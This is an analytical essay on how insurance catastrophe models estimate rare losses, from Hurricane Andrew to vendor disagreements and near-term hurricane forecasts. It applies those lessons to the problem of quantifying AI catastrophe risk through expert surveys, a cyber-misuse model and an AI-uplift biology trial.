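# What the failures of insurance catastrophe models predict about quantifying AI tail risk

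## How a catastrophe model turns disasters into prices

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation of disasters, most of which have never happened. Given a list of the properties an insurer covers, the model simulates thousands of imagined years of hurricanes or earthquakes and estimates the probability of each size of loss. Insurers use the results to set premiums and to decide how many houses to cover on one stretch of coast and how much protection to buy for themselves. Most license their models from specialist vendors such as Verisk (formerly Applied Insurance Research, or AIR), Moody's RMS, and Karen Clark and Company. Vendors started with American hurricanes and earthquakes in the 1980s and later added flood, wildfire, terrorism and pandemic disease. Some people now want similar estimates for catastrophes that AI might cause, and the method's record with hurricanes is a reasonable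 place to look for what would go wrong.

### Why past claims are not enough

Most insurance needs no simulation. *In Nature's Casino* (Lewis, 2007) gives the example of Geico, which insured more than seven million American drivers. Nobody can foresee a particular crash, but with so many drivers the yearly total is easy to predict, and last year's claims are a good guide to next year's. *What is a catastrophe model?*, by the consulting firm Milliman, gives two conditions for relying on past claims: there must be enough of them, and the past must resemble the future.

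Averaging past losses works poorly for hurricanes. John Kollar of the Insurance Services Office, an industry body, explained in Business Insurance's *Computer models offer insurers more data on risk* (1997) that rate makers used to rely on 30 years of losses. There were few destructive hurricanes in the 1960s and 1970s, so the average came out low. A storm with a 2% chance each year has about a 55% chance of not occurring in a given 30-year period, and an insurer that averaged losses over a period without the storm would charge nothing for it. If the storm occurred once, the insurer would treat it as a one-in-30-year event and charge too much.

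Meanwhile the property in the storm's path changes. Karen Clark, who later founded AIR, made this her main objection to claims averages in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (1986). The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 caused $364 million of losses, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars, but some estimates for the same earthquake striking the city in the 1980s exceeded $30 billion. Correcting for inflation does not help much when the city has grown. Insured property in Florida's coastal counties also grew, from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993, according to *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998).

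Hurricane Andrew came ashore near Homestead, Florida, about 20 miles south of downtown Miami, on 24 August 1992. Before the storm, many weather experts thought the worst possible American hurricane would cost insurers less than $10 billion, according to the rating agency A. M. Best, cited by Lecomte and Gahagan. Clark told Insurance & Technology that people in the business had a ceiling of $7 billion in mind. On the morning of the storm, Lewis writes, the talk at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, was that Andrew could not cost more than $6 billion. *Risky business* (Hirji, 2012) attributes the same figure to insurers' actuarial models, which made statistical projections from past claims. Clark, who at nine o'clock knew only the storm's path and strength, ran her model and faxed insurers an estimate of $13 billion. One insurer rang to laugh at it, saying Andrew had hit "a few mobile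 homes and an Air Force base". Months later the industry's official count came to $15.5 billion, which according to Lewis was more than all the premiums insurers had ever collected in Dade County.

Counts of the insurers that Andrew ruined run from seven to sixteen, and nine is the best answer. Lecomte and Gahagan name nine companies that failed as a direct result, eight of them based in Florida. Those eight each had a surplus, the money an insurer holds beyond what it expects to owe, of between $1.4 million and $4.4 million. A tenth company failed indirectly. Florida requires surviving insurers to pay the claims of failed ones through a guaranty fund. The failures left more than $400 million of claims unpaid, and the state doubled the levy, which caused American Property and Casualty, with a surplus of $2.1 million, to fail. Florida Senate staff also counted ten. The popular figure of eleven,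 which appears in AIR's retrospective, Churney and Ma (2012), comes without a list of names. The sixteen in Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) is an industry institute's count of failures across 1992 and 1993.

The insurers that failed were tiny. R Street Institute's *Florida's Failing Insurers* (2022) lists seven of them with about 80,000 policies in total. The insolvencies are therefore as much evidence of thin capital as of bad forecasting. Damage was more widespread among the companies that survived. Churney and Ma count about 30 that lost much of their equity, and by early 1993, 39 insurers had told the state they planned to cancel or not renew 844,433 policies.

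After that, insurers bought models. *Evolution of Earthquake Risk Modeling* (Grossi, Dong and Boissonnade, 2008), written by three employees of the model vendor RMS, estimates that 10% to 12% of property insurers used catastrophe models in March 1994 and 90% in 2008. Milliman credits the models with the industry's survival of Hurricane Katrina in 2005. They probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because Florida also set up a state reinsurance fund, and investors put more than $4 billion into twelve new reinsurers within a year and a half of Andrew.

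### The four modules

Any catastrophe model needs a catalogue of events, a rule that turns the force of an event into damage, a record of the property exposed, and the terms of the insurance policies. Writers divide the model in slightly different ways (Hirji has three components, Grossi and colleagues have four steps).

The event catalogue is a list of imagined disasters, each with a yearly probability. Clark's 1986 hurricane model is a useful example because the paper prints nearly every step. She used weather records from 1900 to 1985, during which 113 hurricanes made landfall in the United States. The loss figures for those storms were sparse and unreliable, but the physical measurements were good. For each simulated year, the program drew a number of landfalls from a probability distribution that matched the record, in which 26 of the 86 years had none. It then drew a place on the coast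 for each storm. Several stretches of coast had no recorded storm, but Clark saw no reason to think their true chance was zero. She therefore smoothed the counts along the shoreline, so that each stretch's estimated frequency depended partly on its neighbours' counts.

The program then drew four properties for the storm: the air pressure at its centre (the lower the pressure, the stronger the winds), the distance from the centre to the strongest winds, the forward speed, and the angle at which it crossed the coast. From these it computed a wind speed for every zip code in the area, which fell with distance from the strongest winds and with time after landfall. Clark ran this for 2,000 simulated years, and Verisk now uses a catalogue of 100,000 simulated years.

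Meteorologists set upper and lower bounds on each property of the storm, "somewhat subjectively" in Clark's words. The program redrew any value outside those bounds, so no storm in the catalogue could be worse than the experts believed possible.

The vulnerability module converts force into damage using damage functions, curves that give the share of a building's value lost at each wind speed or strength of shaking. Engineers draw separate curves for different types of building, because a masonry house withstands wind better than a wooden one. Estimating repair costs is a further, messier step. In Hirji's example, a storm tears off a tenth of a roof's tiles, but the roofer may have to replace many more, depending on how the tiles interlock and whether new ones would match. Modellers therefore adjust the curves against insurers' old claims files.

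The exposure module describes each insured building's location, construction, age and replacement cost. This data usually comes from the insurer, and the vendor has no way to check it. *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a white paper by the academics and insurance practitioners of the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, uses the example of a flat on the 25th floor of a tower block. The inputs it lists for that flat include the street address, the sums insured and the deductible, but not the floor.

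The policy-terms module calculates how much of each loss the insurer pays. A deductible is the first part of a loss, which the customer bears. A limit is the most the insurer will pay. If a house has a $5,000 deductible and a $300,000 limit, a storm that does $60,000 of damage costs the insurer $55,000, and one that does $4,000 of damage costs it nothing. The model has to apply these terms house by house and event by event, because the insurer's payment depends on how the damage is spread across houses and events, not only on the total. If a weak storm does $3,000 of damage to each of a hundred such houses, the total is $300,000 and the insurer pays nothing. If a tornado destroys one house and doesn't damage the others, the total is again $300,000, but the insurer pays $295,000.

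### From simulated years to a price

Together, the modules produce a total loss for each simulated year, often zero. The industry relies mostly on two summaries of these losses. The average annual loss is the expected loss per year, calculated as the mean across all simulated years. The exceedance probability curve gives, for each size of loss, the yearly chance of a loss at least that large. People usually express points on the curve as odds. The 1-in-200 loss, for instance, has a 0.5% chance of being reached or exceeded in any given year, so it can occur without 199 years of smaller losses coming first. Solvency II, the European Union's rules on insurers' capital, uses the 1-in-200 level.

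A catalogue of four events is enough to show how these numbers behave, assuming at most one happens in a year.

| Event | Yearly chance | Insured loss | Chance × loss | Yearly chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $1 billion | $0.10 billion | 15.4% |
| B | 4% | $5 billion | $0.20 billion | 5.4% |
| C | 1% | $20 billion | $0.20 billion | 1.4% |
| D | 0.4% | $60 billion | $0.24 billion | 0.4% |

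The fourth column adds up to the average annual loss, $0.74 billion, although about 85 years in 100 cost nothing and the rest cost between $1 billion and $60 billion. The last column is a four-step version of the exceedance probability curve, which looks smooth in a real model because it has thousands of points. The 1-in-250 loss is the largest loss whose chance in that column is at least 0.4%, which here is $60 billion.

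If a modeller had never thought of event D, the modelled average annual loss would be $0.50 billion, about a third lower. The 1-in-250 loss would be $20 billion instead of $60 billion. The 1-in-200 loss would still be $20 billion, because D's 0.4% chance is just below the 0.5% cut-off. An insurer that keeps enough capital for the 1-in-200 loss would therefore keep the same amount with or without D in the catalogue, although D contributes more to the average annual loss than any other event.

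The probability assigned to D matters as much as whether the model includes it. If the true annual chance is 0.8% rather than 0.4%, the average annual loss rises to $0.98 billion and the 1-in-200 loss rises from $20 billion to $60 billion. A few decades of observation are not enough to distinguish between those two probabilities.

Insurers pass part of such losses on by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Suppose the company in the example buys cover for $15 billion of loss above its first $5 billion. If C happens, the reinsurer pays $15 billion and the company pays the remaining $5 billion. If D happens, the company is left with $45 billion, because the reinsurer still pays only $15 billion. D is missing from the catalogue, so no listed event would cost the company more than $5 billion, and the cover looks complete. A firm that relies on its model in good faith can become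 insolvent in roughly this way, even after buying reinsurance.

The price of insurance starts from the average annual loss. The reinsurer in the example has a 1.4% chance each year of paying $15 billion, which averages $0.21 billion a year, and it would go broke in the long run if it charged less. It will charge more, to cover its expenses and to compensate whoever provides the $15 billion it must always have available. Clark's paper explains why the average alone is not a safe price. An insurer that sets aside the expected loss every year breaks even eventually, but the catastrophe may arrive in year three, when the fund is nearly empty. She also described how business in a dangerous area looks very profitable as long as nothing happens, which attracts rival insurers, and how competition can then push the charge for catastrophes towards zero just before the money is needed.

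The gap between the average loss and the tail can be very wide. For a hypothetical company with $7.2 billion of insured property, Clark's model gave an average annual hurricane loss of $9 million and a 1-in-100 loss of $118 million, thirteen times the average. For all the natural perils it models worldwide, Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) puts the average annual insured loss at $171 billion, the 1-in-100 loss at $477 billion and the 1-in-250 loss at $606 billion. The global 1-in-100 loss is less than three times the average, mostly because the risk is spread across the world. Japanese earthquakes and Florida hurricanes seldom come in the same year, so a quiet year in one place partly offsets a bad year in another. A company that insures property on only one coast lacks that offset. Verisk adds that the average is a long-run figure, not what to expect in a particular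 year.

### Two kinds of error

People who complain that a model missed a disaster may mean either of two errors. The vendor's risk curve, drawn before the event, may have given such a loss too small a chance, or the vendor's loss estimate, issued just after the event, may have been too low. The famous Andrew comparison of $6 billion, $13 billion and $15.5 billion concerns estimates made after landfall, at least on Lewis's account. It is therefore evidence that Clark's program could estimate the loss from a storm that had already struck, but not that she had the odds of such a storm right.

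After a storm, the modeller enters its actual track and strength instead of using the catalogue, so the loss estimate depends on the vulnerability curves, the exposure data and the policy terms. AIR's $13 billion estimate for Hurricane Andrew was 16% below the final count. Lewis links the shortfall to South Florida builders who had ignored the building code, which left houses weaker than they should have been. Vendors' estimates differ even when the storm is fixed. When three of them modelled the 1926 Miami hurricane hitting the city as it was in 2007, they got $63 billion, $80 billion and $106 billion. For a repeat of Andrew on the same track today, Insurance Journal reports estimates of about $100 billion from both RMS and Verisk and $70 billion from Karen Clark and Company.

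Errors of this sort come to light within months or years, as the claims arrive, but an error in the risk curve can last for decades. Clark acknowledged in 1986 that no actual data exist to compare with a distribution of losses over thousands of years. Modellers can only test the parts, checking that simulated storms resemble real ones and that damage curves match old claims where those survive. She argued that this was still far better than the alternatives, and their results in 1992 make it hard to disagree.

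A loss that falls inside a model's range does not show that the model's yearly chances were correct. Churney and Ma say that AIR's catalogue in 1992 already contained Florida hurricanes costing more than $40 billion, and that Andrew's final bill "fell well within" the firm's expectations. That is a generous test of the firm's own model, because a catalogue that runs from nothing to more than $40 billion would include almost any hurricane. Andrew's $15.5 billion loss was enough to refute the belief that hurricanes cannot cost more than $7 billion or $10 billion, but no single loss can confirm that its chance was 1% and not 3%.

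Within weeks, *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992) argued that Andrew was not a freak event and that a severe storm over Long Island and New England could cost well over $20 billion. Insurers should expect to pay for multi-billion-dollar hurricanes every few years on average. This was a claim about the curve, based on the catalogue and two decades of coastal building. The accuracy of Clark's fax on the morning of the storm had no bearing on the claim, though the fax is surely why people listened.

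### The same questions about AI

Suppose an AI system contributes to a catastrophe, such as an attack planned with its help or a fault that spreads through thousands of businesses at once. The victims might sue the frontier AI developer (the company that built the underlying general-purpose model), the business that put the model into a product, or the person who misused it, and any of these may have an insurer. To price that liability, a modeler would apply Clark's hurricane method to AI by listing the possible disasters, giving each a yearly chance and a cost, and working out how much of the cost would fall on each defendant. If the four events in the table were AI disasters and a liability cap legally limited the developer's bill to $20 billion, its expected cost would fall from $0.74 billion to $0.58 billion a year. Event D would still do $60 billion of harm, and victims or taxpayers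 would bear the other $40 billion.

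## Estimating rare losses from short records and changing hazards

European capital rules use a 1-in-200-year loss as their standard. Thirty years of records have only a 14% chance of containing a loss that large, and a century of records has a 39% chance. Years without such a loss are also weak evidence that the risk is lower. A loss with a 0.5% yearly chance has a 5% chance of not occurring in 598 years, so an insurer would need about six centuries without one to be 95% confident that the yearly chance is below 0.5%. Nobody has records that long, and the coast would have changed since the earliest ones.

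A catalogue of 100,000 simulated years comes from distributions that modellers fitted to about a century of real storms. Simulating more years makes the results smoother but adds no knowledge of hurricanes. Beyond the largest recorded storms, the curve depends on which formula the modeller chose and where the experts set the upper bounds.

In 1999 David Miller, an analyst at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, calculated the uncertainty that comes from the short hurricane record alone. For a large national portfolio, at the 1-in-100 level and beyond, it came to multiples of the estimated loss. Guy Carpenter's *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges* (2011) lists further sources of error: the modeller may have chosen the wrong type of formula, left out something relevant (such as the effect of El Niño on landfalls or a new legal reading of the policy), or lost accuracy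 through approximations in the calculation. With rough allowances for all of these, the firm estimated about a two-in-three chance that the true 1-in-100 loss lay between 50% and 230% of the modelled one. An insurer whose model gives $1,117,243,572 should therefore read it as roughly $1 billion, and possibly half or more than twice that.

Those figures are for a national portfolio. About 30% of the major hurricanes recorded striking the United States have hit Florida, and about 16% have hit Texas. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so this part of the uncertainty is 1.8 times as wide for an insurer with houses only in Florida and 2.5 times as wide for one with houses only in Texas. Vendors were slow to publish ranges of their own. At a Bermuda conference in 1997, users pressed them for a figure at the 1-in-100 level, but no modeller would give one.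 When the three main vendors later reported ranges to the Florida commission that reviews hurricane models, Guy Carpenter judged all three too narrow, one of them by a huge margin.

### How far vendors disagree

The spread between vendors is a tempting measure of uncertainty, but it is too small, because vendors share much of their data and science. It is still large. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA), which insures property on the Texas coast against wind and hail, runs four vendors' models on the same 292,858 buildings. TWIA's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2026) gives these results for storms, using each vendor's view of the next few years:

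| Loss level | Lowest of four | Highest of four | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-20 | $1.6 billion | $2.1 billion | 1.35 |
| 1-in-50 | $3.5 billion | $4.9 billion | 1.39 |
| 1-in-100 | $5.8 billion | $8.5 billion | 1.46 |
| 1-in-500 | $11.8 billion | $18.4 billion | 1.56 |
| 1-in-1,000 | $14.6 billion | $22.4 billion | 1.53 |

The gap between vendors' estimates mostly widens as the loss gets rarer. Texas law requires the association to have enough funds for at least a 1-in-50 year, and that minimum varies by $1.4 billion depending on which vendor's estimate its board accepts. Estimates differed proportionally more in an older comparison. Hayes (2011), a presentation to actuaries, reports that in 1996 four models put the 1-in-100 loss for one test portfolio at $31 million, $38 million, $40 million and $57 million.

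Flood models look better against past claims, but that comparison leaves out the rarest years. *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026) compares them with claims since 1978 from the National Flood Insurance Program, the federal scheme behind most American home flood insurance. The three models that the program uses for pricing give an average loss of $1.80 a year per $1,000 of cover, within 4% of the $1.74 in the claims. The comparison stops at the 1-in-150 year because the worst year in the claims was about that rare. Without this cut-off, the models' average rises to $2.63, so nearly a third of the modelled average loss comes from years worse than any on record. The match with history is no evidence about that part. The result also depends on the period chosen, since claims from 2000 onwards average $2.37, 36% above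 the full record.

Other vendors were much further apart. For Florida, Karen Clark and Company's flood model gives a yearly loss of $0.17 per $1,000, while four others range from $1.81 to $2.75. Part of the difference comes from the damage curves. In fifteen feet of inland water, Clark's firm limits damage to 56.8% of a building's value, while two rivals assume 72% and 73.7%. That can hardly explain a more than tenfold gap. Dusseau and colleagues also point to the firm's simpler method of spreading storm surge over land, which fills the coast like a bathtub. Vendors disagree even more about single buildings. *Comparing Climate Risk Vendors* (Paisley, 2025) reports on 13 vendors who assessed the same 100 properties, and one vendor could rate a property as highly exposed to flooding while another found no exposure.

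Catastrophe models sometimes agree most where there is the least evidence. In 2023 Guy Carpenter compared three vendors' models of cyber insurance, which covers losses from events such as hacking and ransomware. According to Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high* (2023), the models' estimates of the 1-in-50 loss ranged from $5 billion to $25 billion (fivefold), while their estimates of the 1-in-200 loss ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion (about twofold). No cyber event on the 1-in-200 scale has ever happened. Nobody can know more about that level than about the 1-in-50 level, so the closer agreement probably comes from modellers making similar guesses.

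### What a new version does to the numbers

In February 2011 RMS released version 11 of its US hurricane model, which assumed higher inland wind speeds, weaker buildings and more storm surge. Peter Nakada, an RMS manager, wrote in *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (2011) that the estimate of the whole industry's 1-in-100 loss rose by about 50%. The expected loss on catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens, roughly doubled. Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011) reported increases of 20% to 100% for individual insurers, with some Texas estimates doubling. In Florida, insurers that had avoided the coast were among the worst affected, because the new version carried damaging winds further inland. Most companies there saw increases of 50% to 70%, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Braces as RMS Model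 Makes Landfall* (2011), and at least six stopped taking new business.

Michael Kerner of the insurer Zurich complained, "Nothing has changed but the model tells me that something has changed." He was right that the insured buildings had not changed, but either the old estimate or the new one had to be badly wrong, and insurers had used the old one to decide how much reinsurance to buy. A 50% revision is well inside the 50% to 230% range that Guy Carpenter had published twelve years earlier, so it should not have surprised anyone who took that range seriously.

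Bond investors barely changed their prices after the RMS update. They had usually charged about twice the modelled expected loss plus five percentage points, so a bond with an expected loss of 1% paid 7%. The update raised that bond's expected loss to about 2%, but Nakada found that investors now charged 0.9 times RMS's figure plus 5.1 points, or 6.9%. He concluded that they trusted models to rank bonds by risk and used something else, perhaps intuition, to set the level. David LaLonde, an executive at AIR, had said much the same about the use of models after Katrina. He told actuaries that the models estimate relative risk and are "not always there to give you the absolute level of risk" (*Lessons learned from 2005's Katrina and 2006's calm hurricane season*, Insurance Journal, 2007).

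The Version 11 revision was unusually large, but vendors keep revising their models in both directions. AIR's 2010 update changed the estimated average annual loss of Guy Carpenter's clients by between -21% and +62%. In Texas, the value that TWIA insured grew by 12% in the year to November 2025. Impact Forecasting, which kept the same model version, raised its estimate of average annual loss by 9%. Verisk and Cotality both had new versions, and Verisk's estimate rose by 19% while Cotality's fell by 1%. This suggests that the two updates moved the estimate by about a tenth each, one up and one down.

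### The near-term hurricane models

Revisions like these don't show whether models' estimates tend to be too high or too low. The best test came after the hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, which cost insurers more than $80 billion, according to Clark (2009). Until then, vendors had estimated storm frequency from the whole record since about 1900. Many in the industry now believed that hurricanes had become more frequent and wanted models of the next five years instead.

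St. John (2010), in *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, an investigation for the Sarasota Herald-Tribune, reconstructed how RMS built its hurricane forecast for 2006 to 2010. In October 2005, six weeks after Katrina, the company gathered four scientists in Bermuda and asked how many hurricanes they expected over that period. They gave four different answers, all above the historical average, and RMS took the mean. This raised the expected number of major hurricanes striking the United States each year from 0.63 to 0.90. "We were just winging it," one of the four, Jim Elsner of Florida State University, said later. Elsner had also wanted to discuss where the storms would go, because his research suggested they would shift towards the Carolinas. The facilitator told him there was no time, and RMS placed most of the increase in Florida.

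The rating agency A. M. Best then began using the new model to test insurers against two 1-in-100 hurricanes in a row, and found the industry $82 billion short. AIR and EQECAT, the third large vendor, issued their own near-term models, although AIR warned clients that it considered only its long-term version credible. Florida's reviewers planned to reject the RMS model, partly because of how the company had chosen its experts, and RMS withdrew it in 2007. Georgia was the only other state to reject such models, according to Claims Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (2007).

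Karen Clark, by then running a consultancy, compared the forecasts for 2006 to 2010 with actual insured losses. Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co* gives her totals as $60.4 billion for AIR, $68.2 billion for EQECAT and $67.2 billion for RMS, against actual losses of $15.2 billion. The forecasts were about 4 to 4.5 times too high, but the near-term adjustment caused only part of the error. Clark's calculation assumed a long-term average of $10 billion a year, so a model using the old frequencies would have given $50 billion, still more than three times the actual losses. In the vendors' replies in PropertyCasualty360 (2011), David Smith of EQECAT pointed out that losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 but about $15 billion a year from 2004, and that all three vendors' models were giving $12 billion or $13 billion. Measured from 2004,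 the models would have looked too low.

RMS's model looks worse when judged by storm counts, which are less volatile than losses. It implied at least 11 hurricane landfalls in the five years, but four occurred, none of them in Florida. If storms arrive independently and 11 was the right average, four or fewer would occur less than 2% of the time. The record behind Clark's 1986 model averages six or seven landfalls per five years, and at that rate four or fewer would occur about a fifth of the time. Analysts count landfalls differently, so the comparison is rough, but it favours the long record.

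RMS answered that it had estimated an average over many five-year periods and had never meant to predict the number in any one of them. That is a fair statistical point, but it makes the forecast almost impossible to test, because RMS did not keep the method long enough to cover many such periods. In 2008 it asked seven experts to rank 39 climate models, and the expected number of major landfalls fell from 0.9 to 0.8 a year. One of the seven, Roger Pielke of the University of Colorado, later ranked the same models with a random number generator and got nearly the same answer. A broker at Towers Watson told St. John that many insurers had been quick to adopt the near-term view when it raised loss estimates but had disregarded the reduction.

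Catastrophe models can overestimate losses, as RMS's near-term hurricane model probably did. In Claims Journal's *RMS Defends ‘Near Term’ Hurricane Model, Denies Collusion* (2007), an RMS vice president expected at least ten more years of elevated activity in the North Atlantic. The Atlantic did stay active, with a near-record season in 2010, but few storms made landfall. Clark noted in PropertyCasualty360 in 2016 that Florida had gone ten years without a hurricane, which was unprecedented in the historical record. Two bad seasons had led insurers to expect too much loss after Katrina, much as a few quiet decades had led them to underestimate it before Andrew.

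### The chance that the estimate is wrong

An estimate of a very rare event can be wrong in a way that no range around the number captures, because the argument behind it may be unsound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows, using as their test case the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion has only estimated P(X|A), the chance given that its own reasoning holds. The full chance is

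P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the total probability, and the case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion. The total is slightly over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

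A flaw rate of one in a thousand is generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the leading ones do, and many flawed papers never reach retraction. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and audits of working spreadsheets find errors in about 88% of them. Nuclear power offers a real comparison, cited by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party: designers put the chance of a meltdown at about one in a million per reactor per year, and the world has had three major accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or two in 10,000. (The design figure is for newer reactors than the ones that failed, so some of that gap may be real progress.)

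Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for the chance that an argument is unsound raises a tiny probability estimate. An estimate of one in a billion leaves almost no room below it, so practically any value that P(X|not A) might take is higher. The same reasoning lowers an estimate very close to certainty. For ordinary probabilities, they accept that if the argument is unsound, the true chance could be lower or higher than the estimate.

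Insurance numbers fall between these cases. Suppose a hurricane model has a 10% chance of being seriously wrong, in which case the true yearly chance of some loss is 2%. If the model puts the chance of that loss at 1 in 200, the corrected chance is 0.65%, or about 1 in 154, a modest change. If the model puts it at 1 in 10,000, the corrected chance is 0.21%, or about 1 in 480, more than twenty times the model's estimate. The near-term hurricane models fit this pattern. They dealt with fairly common events, for which a bad argument can make an estimate too high or too low, and their estimates were too high.

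The weak point of the argument is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed, because someone has to make that number up. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total probability in the original example is only two in a billion. The formula therefore can't supply the right answer, but it shows that a tiny estimate is only as credible as the case that the event is very unlikely even if the analysis is wrong.

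A second, independent argument reduces the problem, since both would have to be flawed at once. Hiring a second vendor does not provide one, because the traditional catastrophe models all take essentially the same approach, as Clark pointed out in 2016.

### Hazards that respond

Hurricane frequencies drift, but terrorism adds a further difficulty because attackers choose their targets partly by looking at the defences. Within about a year of the attacks of 11 September 2001, AIR, EQECAT and RMS had each released a terrorism model. With so few large attacks to learn from, the vendors relied on expert judgement for the frequencies. AIR recruited people who had worked in counterterrorism for agencies such as the FBI and the CIA, and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. RMS also used game theory, reasoning that better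 protection of one target makes attackers more likely to pick another.

Terrorism models estimate the damage from a given attack fairly reliably, because engineers know what a truck bomb does to the buildings around it. In 2006 the American Academy of Actuaries used AIR's model to estimate insured losses in New York at about $12 billion for a truck bomb and $778 billion for a large nuclear, chemical or biological attack. These estimates assume the attack happens, so they don't depend on how likely it is.

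The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of senior American financial officials, reported in 2006 that insurers had become much better at measuring how much they had at stake in one place, but had little confidence in estimates of how often terrorist attacks would come. The same year, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks and put its main finding in the report's title, *Measuring and Predicting Losses from Unconventional Weapons Is Difficult*.

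The harshest review was of a government model, the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), the National Research Council found mathematical mistakes and far more detail than the data supported. It also objected that the department had given each of an attacker's choices, such as which germ to use, a fixed probability, as though it were a matter of luck. Under that assumption, a stockpile of anthrax drugs removes the anthrax share of the risk. A real attacker who knew of the stockpile could switch to something else, so the benefit would be smaller than the model showed.

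The United States has had no terrorist attack on the scale of September 11 in the twenty-five years since, but that record is too short to establish how often such attacks occur. At 95% confidence, it is compatible with a yearly chance as high as 11%. The modellers' attack rates may have been too high, the defences may have worked, or the country may have been lucky. The Treasury collects data each year on what insurers charge for terrorism cover, but the data can't show whether those prices match the risk.

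### Four years of AI

Frontier AI has a shorter record than any of these hazards. If the record starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it holds four years without a catastrophe. Those years alone can't exclude a yearly chance as high as 53% at 95% confidence. Other knowledge rules out a chance that high, but the four years barely help distinguish between much lower ones. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is 92% if the yearly chance is 1 in 50 and 99.6% if it is 1 in 1,000.

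The hazard also changes from year to year, so the years are not repeated draws from one hazard. The systems of 2022 could barely write a working program, and those of 2026 carry out long tasks on their own, for far more users. Developers add safeguards after each bad incident, and people who want to misuse the systems look for ways past them, so the hazard responds to defenses, as terrorism does. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which proposes pricing AI subscriptions with insurance mathematics, concludes that the actuarial tools for catastrophe are mature but that calibrating them is an unsolved problem. According to the paper, they can be calibrated only by analogy with events such as cloud outages.

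That leaves expert judgement, and experts disagree much more than the vendors of hurricane models do. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports a long tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants included specialists in each threat and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey, which asked AI researchers about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) used the estimate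 in a satire on how the company's lawyers might word its share offering.

| Who | Stated chance | Same chance spread evenly over the years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 a year |
| AI specialists in the same tournament (median) | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 a year |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% within 100 years | 1 in 2,000 a year |
| Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% within a decade | over 1 in 95 a year |

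The last column is crude, because few of these people think the risk is spread evenly. But the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 200, while the four vendors in Texas differed by a factor of 1.5. An insurer using the 1-in-200 standard would have to count the event if it used Hubinger's figure, but could ignore it if it used any of the others. The tournament's two groups debated for months, with rewards for persuasive arguments, but hardly moved towards each other.

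Checking short-term forecasts has given a little evidence about whom to trust. The median superforecaster in the tournament expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. Both groups' forecasts were too late, the superforecasters' more so, which is some reason to think their risk estimates are too low as well. The evidence is weak because someone can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

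Ord and colleagues' formula matters more for arguments that a particular AI system poses a negligible risk than for estimates of several percent. The chance of an error in such an argument could easily exceed the estimated risk. When an estimate is several percent, flawed reasoning could have made it too high or too low, and a sceptic can fairly say that Hubinger's number may be much too high.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a catastrophe model. It breaks nine kinds of cyberattack into steps. For each kind, it estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do, then combines the estimates by simulation. The inputs came from a Delphi panel, as AIR's had for terrorism, and from language models playing the part of experts. Both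 judged what a system's scores on standard hacking tests would mean for real attacks. This is an advance on asking people for one number, because a critic can dispute a particular step. But the link from test scores to attacks is a matter of opinion at every step, and there is no insurance claims data to correct it.

Unlike hurricanes, AI can be tested in experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that model the steps of making a virus. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, which was not a significant difference. Averaged over the individual tasks, AI raised the success rate by an estimated factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even for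 the models tested, then, AI may have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The participants worked in the summer of 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the paper came out. Someone pricing the risk at the end of 2026 would be using a measurement of systems several generations old.

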